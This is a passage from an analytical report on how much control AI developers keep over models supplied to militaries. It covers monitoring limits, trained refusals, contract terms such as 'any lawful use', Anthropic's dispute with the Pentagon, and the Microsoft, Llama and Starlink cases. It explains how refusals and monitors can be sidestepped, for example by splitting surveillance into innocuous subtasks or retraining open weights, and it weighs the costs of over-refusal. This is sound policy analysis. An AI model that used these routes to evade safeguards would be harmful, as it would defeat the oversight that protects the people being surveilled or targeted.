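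The order on contract terms matters most for developer control because it requires wording that lets the military use a model for anything legal. Hegseth also wanted models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The arms race is a less clear explanation for this order. Hegseth put it under a heading that rejects "Utopian Idealism", beside a ban on models with ideological "tuning", so distrust of the companies' politics may have mattered as much as fear of a foreign rival.

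The unclassified text doesn't name any rival state and describes the United States as already ahead of its adversaries. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a large lead can take more safety precautions than a team with a small one. If Hegseth was right that the United States was ahead, the Pentagon could have been more cautious, unless the lead was narrow or shrinking.

The pace has not slowed since. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported another set of deadlines in December for a new command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

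Fear of falling behind can also strengthen a developer's bargaining position. Senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the agency could keep using Anthropic's products despite the Pentagon's ban on the company. Urgency gives a government more reason to press a developer for better terms, but it also makes driving away the developer with the best model more harmful to the government.

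### What Russia and China are doing

Russia's recent drones, such as the one that apparently chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, partly support the Pentagon's fears. Arbel and Tokson write that both Russia and Ukraine now use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Because both sides jam radio signals, neither army can risk being the only one that doesn't automate, a situation close to the one in the first payoff table. But this rivalry is between Russia and Ukraine, and it has produced small drones with simple software, so it is weak evidence that Russia is close to the United States in using general-purpose models.

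American politicians mention China more than any other rival, but outsiders know much less about Chinese military AI than about American military AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and some Chinese scholars have written about a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the Chinese military displayed uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones. These statements and displays don't show how well the machines work or whether a person must approve their attacks.

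The gap between American and Chinese civilian AI has sometimes been small. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The Chinese military could adopt such models quickly if it had good access to them, but it would still have to connect them to its own data and weapons, and that work is mostly secret.

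Schmidt's commission predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably test their military AI less rigorously than the United States does. The public evidence does not settle whether this came true for China. A government that worries about its army's loyalty may be especially reluctant to field weapons that act without orders.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. The description alone could encourage people to cut corners. The stag hunt shows how it could also start a real race. Suppose Chinese planners think there is a 60% chance that the United States will keep a person in charge of each attack, which is high enough for China to do the same. Then, before either country has automated anything, the planners read that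 "speed wins" and lower their estimate to 40%. That is too low for China to keep restraining itself, so it automates. American officials see the Chinese programme and conclude that they were right to hurry.

Arbel and Tokson make a similar argument, and use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that becomes true because people act on it. The account is plausible but hard to test. Records of Chinese officials citing American statements as a reason to speed up would be good evidence, but they are unlikely to become public soon. Chinese planners can also see American drones and budgets, which might alarm them whatever American officials said. Scharre nonetheless advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", because a rival that believes them may take shortcuts with testing.

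Arbel and Tokson also argue that nobody can win this race, because it has no finish line like the Moon landing and because knowledge about AI leaks to rivals. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. When the leader speeds up, its rivals may therefore speed up too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. But those leads depend on factories and practical skills, which are harder to copy.

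Others see more at stake in being first. oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, considers the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post". Even a short lead could matter in war. If one side's drones are much better for six months and a war begins in the third month, the other side has to fight before it can catch up.

### The cost of holding back alone

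A state that shows restraint while its rival automates gets a payoff of 1, the worst possible, in both tables. This is the best argument against unilateral safeguards. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI development for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI that China controls. The argument also applies to a single battle. If American drones wait for approval over a jammed radio link and Chinese drones don't, the United States may lose the battle and, with it, any protection its safeguards offered.

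Scharre accepts that China and Russia care less about safety and the law of war than the United States does, but argues that a military gains in the long run from AI that reliably does what its commanders intend. A state can test its weapons thoroughly without waiting for its rival to do the same. Testing may delay a useful weapon by some months, which is a real drawback if war is near, but it also reduces the chance that the weapon fails in that war.

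The argument from competition is also stronger for some limits than for others. An army could lose a battle because a person had to approve each attack. But a rule against using a model for mass surveillance of a country's own citizens would make little difference in a naval fight with China, so an official who wants to drop that rule needs another reason. A government that demands every lawful use at once, however, does not have to show which uses the race requires.

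## What a developer can see, change or stop after delivery

A developer that objects to a lawful use can forbid it in a contract, but someone then has to notice the use and stop it. Whether the developer can do so depends mostly on whose computers run the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can read requests and close accounts. Once it has delivered a copy to a classified network, it can do neither, though it still decides how the next version will behave.

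### Four powers in four settings

The table lists the four powers that make up developer control and shows what a company can usually do in each setting, though a contract can change some entries.

| Power | Developer's own cloud | Contractor's cloud | Isolated classified network | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See use | Yes, within its privacy promises | Only what the contractor passes on | No | No |
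| Block a request | Yes, with live filters and trained refusals | Trained refusals, plus any filters the contractor runs | Trained refusals only | Trained refusals, while they last |
| Change the model | Yes, at any time | By supplying a new version | By supplying a new version that the government accepts | Only in later releases |
| Cut off service | Yes, at once | Through the contractor | No, but it can withhold new versions | No |

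Suppose an intelligence unit wants to use a model to identify people who went to a protest, which the developer's usage policy forbids. The unit has location records for two million phones and asks the model to find the ones that were in the square that afternoon.

When a military unit uses a model on the developer's own cloud, a filter can score each request and block the answer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes such safeguards on the commercial version of Claude, which detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The developer can also replace the model for every customer or close the unit's account.

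Even with this access, a developer may miss the request. If customers send a million requests a day and 100 of them break the rules, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 95 will be real. Staff may not have time to check so many, and the developer may have promised some customers not to read their data.

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, which runs a copy on its own computers. The developer sees only what the cloud company passes on, which may be little more than usage totals for billing, so it may not know that an intelligence unit is a customer. Refusals trained into the model still work, but a live filter works only if the cloud company runs it. To change the model, the developer supplies a new version, and the cloud company has some control over when customers move to it. The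 developer can cut off service by ending its agreement with the cloud company, but that could affect every customer who uses the model that way, not just the one that broke the rules.

An isolated classified network has no connection to the public internet, so the developer can't watch the model running there or send it commands. The developer can block the request about the protest only by training the model to refuse it before delivery. The developer can offer a new version, which the government may test and turn down. It can also stop supplying new versions, but the copy on the network will keep working.

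If the developer has published the weights, the unit can download the model without telling anyone. The developer can release a more cautious version later or change the licence, but it can't recall copies people already have. Anyone who has the weights can also alter the behaviour the developer trained into the model, including its refusals.

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights to itself, which suggests that the Pentagon can run the model on a classified network but not retrain it. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, writes that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights that let it modify military AI systems with or without the contractor's help. If it obtained such rights over a general-purpose model, along with the weights, it could remove the refusals the developer had trained into the model, as users of open-weight models can.

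### Claude on classified networks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. More is public about this arrangement than about most because Anthropic and the government had to describe it in court.

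On March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denied this. It stated that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch", that its staff can't log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a running model, and that the company can't push changes to a delivered model without the Pentagon's knowledge and approval.

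To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, so it can't update Claude overnight the way a company can update a phone app. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic answers their questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor can't block a response. In August 2026 the district court in California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access, and noted that the government had backed away from claiming otherwise.

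This evidence helped Anthropic in court, but it was also an admission that the company had little control. Its policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If a military unit had broken the policy, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from someone else.

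The government had a better argument about future versions. In September a federal appeals court answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

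Anthropic and the government can both be right, because they are talking about different versions of Claude. If Anthropic delivers one version in March and in April begins to object to something the Pentagon is doing, the March version will go on answering as before. But Anthropic can train the version it delivers in June to decline such requests. The Pentagon can test the June version, reject it and keep the old one, which will fall further behind what rivals are using.

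Wei and Shu recommend that militaries secure the right to stay on a chosen version and to return to an earlier one. This would protect the Pentagon from unwanted changes, but not from falling behind. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models makes staying on an old version even harder. Militaries that place more value on having the latest model leave more power with the company that trains it.

How much the Pentagon should worry about new versions depends on how well it can test them. If testers try 3,000 typical prompts and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A command that sends 20,000 prompts a day could still run into as many as 20 faults daily. A fault that appeared only in rare circumstances, by accident or design, might escape the tests. These limits of testing apply to any developer's model. In the California case, the government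 conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models, and its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A delivered copy is static, so this can't happen to it. Its answers may still become less accurate as the world changes, for instance if an enemy starts to disguise its trucks, but Anthropic wouldn't be the cause.

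Control over future versions gives a developer only limited ability to prevent misuse. It takes effect months late, and withholding the next version would affect the Pentagon's payroll clerks as well as its targeting staff. The developer would also need to know that the misuse was happening.

### What trained refusals can do

A refusal is a model's trained tendency to decline a request. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain kinds of request and for helping with others. The tendency becomes part of the weights, so it stays with the model after delivery. It works without an internet connection or staff, even on a network that the developer will never see. It may also stop a soldier or analyst who is acting without orders when nobody else is watching.

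There is some evidence that refusals do stop government users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that, according to the appeals court, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once prevented tasks these users requested. In the best-documented example, which was hardly misuse, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, in 2025. The prompts seem likely to have been about dangerous germs, since a doctor fighting an outbreak may ask much the same questions as a person planning one. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

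Anthropic has also removed some refusals on purpose. The commercial version of Claude may refuse to work with classified documents, which would make it useless to an intelligence agency, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle them. A developer has to make such choices before delivery, when it can only guess which requests will come up.

The model has very little information about the purpose of a request. An analyst might ask which of 500 vehicles stopped near a certain building more than twice last month. The answer could help protect an embassy from a bomb or identify who visits an opposition politician. The analyst could state the purpose, but the model cannot verify it. Even an honest analyst may not know what a superior will do with the list.

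A large task can also reach the model in small pieces. To monitor a city's phone calls, an agency might have the model transcribe recordings, translate them, match names to addresses and summarise each person's contacts, all of which are ordinary office tasks. This can happen without any intent to deceive the model, because integrators often write programs that send it one document or question at a time and assemble the results elsewhere. Similarly, the inputs to a model that labels objects in drone images may not indicate whether the labels will be used to make a map or guide a missile.

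When a harmful request and a legitimate one look the same, the developer has to choose whether the model refuses both or answers both. Refusing both fails people with good reasons to ask. At 20,000 requests a day, a model that wrongly refused 1% would turn away 200, and one of them might be a request to translate an intercepted message about an ambush. If the model answers both, it offers no protection against the harmful request. A military customer will usually press for fewer refusals. Draft papers obtained by The Intercept and described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* included a request that OpenAI minimise refusals, though both sides say it did not make it into the contract.

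A model's refusals are most useful against obviously objectionable requests, such as an instruction to plan the killing of prisoners. They are much less useful against surveillance, where each step is innocent and the harm comes from the scale and from who is watched. They also do little about a target list built on false records, because the request contains nothing to object to. Surveillance and autonomous weapons were the two uses Anthropic tried to rule out, and both are hard for a model to recognise from a single prompt.

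### Claude in Iran and Venezuela

According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Hegseth had announced a ban on Anthropic by then, but had given the military up to six months to switch suppliers. The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

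The mistaken American strike on the girls' school, on the first day of the war, killed 120 children. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. His answer is believable because Anthropic could not read the military's prompts. This also limited its power to change or stop what the military did with its tools, since Anthropic could not have blocked the use or trained a later model to avoid it without knowing what had happened. The public learned of Claude's role in the campaign from journalists.

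A model's ability to refuse would probably not have saved the school, because the same faulty records would have given the model no basis for treating the school differently from a barracks.

A developer that can't see how customers use its model can ask them, but asking can make them trust the developer less. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Palantir about Claude's role in the operation of January 3, 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Bot Mutiny reports that Michael still wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Other developers may avoid asking such questions for fear of a similar reaction.

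### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had far more technical control over its Israeli customer than Anthropic had over the Pentagon, because the data was stored in Microsoft's own data centres. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered an outside review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

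Microsoft could cut off service, and did so within two months of the first report. It lacked a clear view of what its customer was storing, largely because it had chosen to promise customers that it would not look at their content. In May 2025 the company had said that an earlier review found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith later acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Outsiders therefore discovered the recordings, even though these were stored on Microsoft's own machines.

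The withdrawal may have done little to stop the surveillance. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other business with the Israeli military. A supplier that acts on press reports gives its customer time to prepare, because the customer reads the same reports.

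### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help with intelligence work. It is unclear whether the Chinese army ever put the tool into service.

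Meta's licence terms for Llama prohibited military use. The company said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had no way to see the work, block it, change the researchers' copy or take it back. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT only because the researchers had described it in a paper that June, and Meta would probably never have known otherwise. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would exempt American national security agencies and their contractors from the ban.

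The harm was probably small. Llama was one of several capable open models, and a dataset of 100,000 records is tiny compared with what developers use to train a model from scratch. The case is better evidence of Meta's lack of control than of China's military strength.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows what happens when a supplier can still switch off a service during a war, though it isn't an AI model. Ukrainian forces have relied on it since 2022, and every connection passes through satellites that SpaceX runs. In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones guided through Starlink. There was no coverage near Crimea, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a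 major act of war. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, but he then corrected this account.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. SpaceX had all four powers over the Crimean attack, and it knew about the plan because its customer had asked for help with it. Ukraine's military had little choice but to accept the decision. Governments that see a kill switch as a threat to their authority have cases like this in mind.

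SpaceX knew less about Russia's use of Starlink. Russian troops obtained terminals through middlemen, although the company said it did not sell to Russia. SpaceX could see that a terminal near the front was active, but could not easily tell which army had it. In early 2026 Ukrainian officials reported that Russian attack drones were carrying the terminals. SpaceX could switch off any terminal, but it needed Ukraine to identify the ones that should stay connected. It worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to restrict the service to terminals on an approved list, which cut off many Russian users.

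## Contract limits and the phrase "any lawful use"

SpaceX could enforce its terms by switching off a terminal. A developer whose model runs on an isolated classified network can't do that, so it must rely largely on its contract to prevent lawful uses it objects to. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of a model. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits. Its competitors accepted the phrase, though OpenAI says it kept limits of its own.

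### What makes a limit enforceable

To enforce a contract limit, a supplier needs a clear prohibition, a way to detect a breach, and a remedy. For example, a company might rent out a van on condition that it stays in the country. If a tracker shows that the van has crossed the border, the company can keep the deposit, but without a tracker it has to trust the driver.

A penalty for breaking a contract limit, however harsh, deters an agency only if the developer might detect the violation. Suppose an agency would save $5 million in staff time by breaking a limit, but would lose $100 million if the developer found out and withdrew the model. Breaking the limit saves money on average if the chance of detection is below 5%. If the developer has no means of detection, officials may still keep the promise, out of respect for it or because the Pentagon's own lawyers would object, but the developer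 has to trust them to do so.

A developer's contract remedies against a government are limited. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and can win money afterwards. The AI deals are probably "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules, so the developer would have only the dispute procedures it negotiated. If the military gets the model through an integrator, some of the developer's rights may be in a separate contract with that company.

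OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, but by then the use it objected to would already have happened. The government might also refuse to give up the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### The terms side by side

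Nobody outside the companies and the government has seen all the contracts, so the table compares what the developers, the courts and the press have disclosed.

| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Means of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight | None on classified networks |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Filters on a cloud service, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |
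| Google | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | Not public |
| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | Not public |

Anthropic had already given up most of its usual limits. Its support page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* said in 2025 that the company might let selected government customers analyse foreign intelligence, but that its other restrictions, including those on designing or using weapons, would remain. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 to replace the whole usage policy with "all lawful uses", and the company agreed except on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

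OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract text on the same page is weaker, because it permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

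Google reached its own agreement in April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed the "all lawful use" term through a source. The Information had reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the limits in the deal were "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a clause that denies Google any right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify the reported terms.

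Little is public about xAI's contract beyond its acceptance of similar wording. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted it too.

None of the known surveillance limits protects foreigners. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University points out in *Expert Comment* that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of people abroad.

### What the law leaves open

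The government must obey the law regardless of any contract, so a clause that permits "any lawful use" adds no restriction. It removes the developer's extra limits and leaves the legal ones, which are described below as they stood in early 2026.

| Use of a model | Main restraint | Who could loosen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiretapping an American at home without a court order | The Constitution and statutes | Congress or the courts, within limits |
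| Helping soldiers do ordinary police work inside the country | The Posse Comitatus Act, which has exceptions | Congress |
| Fielding an autonomous weapon without testing or senior review | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon |
| Searching Americans' location records bought from a company | No statute clearly does, though agencies have internal rules | The agencies or the president |

The government is also usually the first to decide what the law means. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed that the president could order the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme. The programme continued in altered form until Congress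 ended it in 2015. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would have had little basis for objecting before then.

A developer can write its own reading of the law into the contract, but it then has to win a dispute with the government over that reading. The dispute may take years, and the military can keep using the model in the meantime.

### Location records for sale

Suppose the intelligence unit in the protest example bought its location records for two million phones from a data broker, a company that gathers them from phone apps. The unit may not need a warrant, because it has not tapped a phone or ordered a phone company to hand over records.

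The Pentagon has bought such data. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a 2021 New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency, with its lawyers' approval, paid for access to Americans' location data without a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court required warrants for some phone location records, but that case concerned records the government had demanded from phone companies, not records it had bought.

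Until recently, the labor needed to read the data was a practical limit. If an analyst needed ten minutes to study each phone's movements, two million phones would take about 167 working years. A model could do the work in far less time and combine the results with web browsing and other purchased records. Amodei argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

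Anthropic's prohibition would probably cover this search, although "mass surveillance" has no standard definition in American law. OpenAI's original text was much less clear. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that limit to existing legal authorities. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told an X user who asked that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercially available data at scale. The Pentagon's lawyers disagreed. A developer can therefore agree to "any lawful use" while misunderstanding what the law allows.

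After public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on March 2. It says the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with purchased personal data. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

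Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the wording was an improvement that went beyond existing law. He also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might evade it, in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" has the same narrow meaning as in the 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps, which covers intercepted messages but not purchased records. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean watching someone over time, so a single search for every phone near one street on one day would be neither. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so his criticism warrants some caution.

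The argument about "surveillance" looks weak, because the clause mentions purchased data, and that would make little sense if no use of purchased data could count as surveillance. The argument about a single search is stronger, and the protest example fits it well. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. If an agency searches a foreign target's contacts and the results include 50,000 Americans, it can say it never intended to watch them.

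Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, reports that bulk analysis of this kind of data was the point on which the Pentagon would not compromise with Anthropic. If so, it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's later wording, unless it read that wording narrowly or trusted OpenAI more.

### A drone that chooses its target

Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to direct a drone that searches an area and attacks any enemy vehicle it finds. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and a drone that couldn't tell a tank from a bus would be hard to use legally. But neither American statutes nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons clearly requires a person to pick each target. If the drone passed its tests and the senior review, the Pentagon could treat this as a lawful use of the model.

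OpenAI's contract clause may not prevent this either. It applies only where law or policy requires human control, and neither clearly requires it for each target. The contract therefore falls further short of OpenAI's red line on weapons than of its red line on surveillance.

OpenAI's other defence is that it runs its models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Astral Codex Ten objects that a model in a data centre could steer a drone by radio, as a human pilot does. Jamming would cut that link, so the restriction does keep the models from steering drones where armies most want autonomy. But a cloud model could still direct drones against an enemy that couldn't jam them, or choose the targets before launch.

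Anthropic's prohibition covers the drone if nobody oversees the attack, wherever the model runs. Its negotiators therefore worried about how the contract would describe oversight. According to Mowshowitz, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate. The Pentagon could have had an honest reason for wanting the phrase, since an enemy might hijack an override.

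### The law at signing or the law today

A clause that refers to the law can mean the law on the day of signing or the law on the day of use. Suppose a Pentagon rule requires an officer to approve each strike when a developer signs a contract in March, and the Pentagon cancels the rule in October. Using the model without an officer's approval in November would breach a contract that fixes the March rules, but not one that follows the current rules.

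Tying a contract to the law as it stood on a set date helps the developer only if the law later becomes looser. If Congress banned the purchase of location data, the government would have to obey, even under a contract that referred to older rules. Setting a date matters most for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking Congress, and the White House ordered it to do so in June 2026.

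OpenAI says its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the 2023 directive by date, so the Pentagon may have to keep meeting that directive's testing standard when it uses OpenAI's models. But the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the permission for all lawful purposes is also undated. The lawyer consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post doubted that the contract's requirements would stay the same if the law changed. Tillipman is more cautious, noting that nobody can settle the question without the full agreement.

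### What The Intercept's documents add

In September 2026 The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the four agreements of July 2025 and later amendments, and many passages are blacked out.

Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may give the companies test data and briefings on its missions and plans, and the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and advise it on how to adopt them. Developers may therefore know more about the military's intentions than their public statements suggest. But briefings about plans are a poor substitute for records of how the military uses a model. Anthropic would not learn from such a briefing, for example, whether an analyst had used its model to search for the people at a protest.

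An OpenAI amendment dated February 27 provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. OpenAI presents them as a safeguard, and one of them might notice a forbidden use. But they would be few in a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. If there were fifty, each would have about 56,000 people to watch. Their job is also to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules could stop them from telling colleagues who lack clearances what they had seen.

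The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. That section might give OpenAI strong powers to check for breaches or hardly any. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements covering classified networks, where one would be most likely to appear.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another amendment, which defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

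The government's handling of the document makes the denial harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. Neither side had produced the correct version when The Intercept published. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but they don't show what OpenAI agreed to.

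A contract that lets a developer's models refuse requests may still conflict with a promise of any lawful use. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other technical safeguards around its models. If a filter blocks a lawful request, it is unclear which term prevails. In his January memorandum, Hegseth asked for models without usage policies that limit lawful applications, which favours the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that goes further by forbidding AI systems to refuse work because of a contractor's "discretionary policies".

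### Why the buyer wants one rule

A commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that accepting use for all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", according to Common Dreams. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials denied wanting the model for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and argued that a private company could not dictate how the government used technology in war. *Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, a partisan newsletter essay, adds that the Constitution, statutes and the chain of command already bind the armed forces.

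The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If military operations depended on software from twenty companies, and each company's rules independently blocked 2% of lawful operations, about a third of lawful operations would break at least one company's rules. Officers would need lawyers to compare twenty policies, and any company could change its policy later. Vague terms make the policies even harder to follow, because an officer can't easily tell when a large search becomes "mass" surveillance.

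This is a good argument against letting every supplier write its own rules, but a weaker one against two prohibitions that the Pentagon could word identically in every contract. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that, to the company's knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single mission, though Anthropic had no way to check.

Israel obtained stricter contract terms than the Pentagon wanted. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to its government, including the military. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they find that Israel has broken their terms of service. Google had said publicly that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow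 its terms. Both statements can be true, but the terms of service give the companies little control if they cannot enforce them by cutting off service.

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 shows why a buyer would want such a clause. The Guardian reported that Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and that its refusal to accept some of Israel's demands hurt its bid. According to the newspaper's account of an Israeli finance ministry analysis, the government could use any service that Israeli law allowed. A company that accepts this principle from several governments has to follow different limits for each, and each government can change its limits.

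## What happens when a developer refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, as any supplier that rejects a buyer's terms can expect. But the government also told every federal agency to stop using Claude and defence contractors to stop all dealings with Anthropic. It then declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from military systems on security grounds. Two courts have since reached different results on whether this was legal.

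### From the first talks to the removal order

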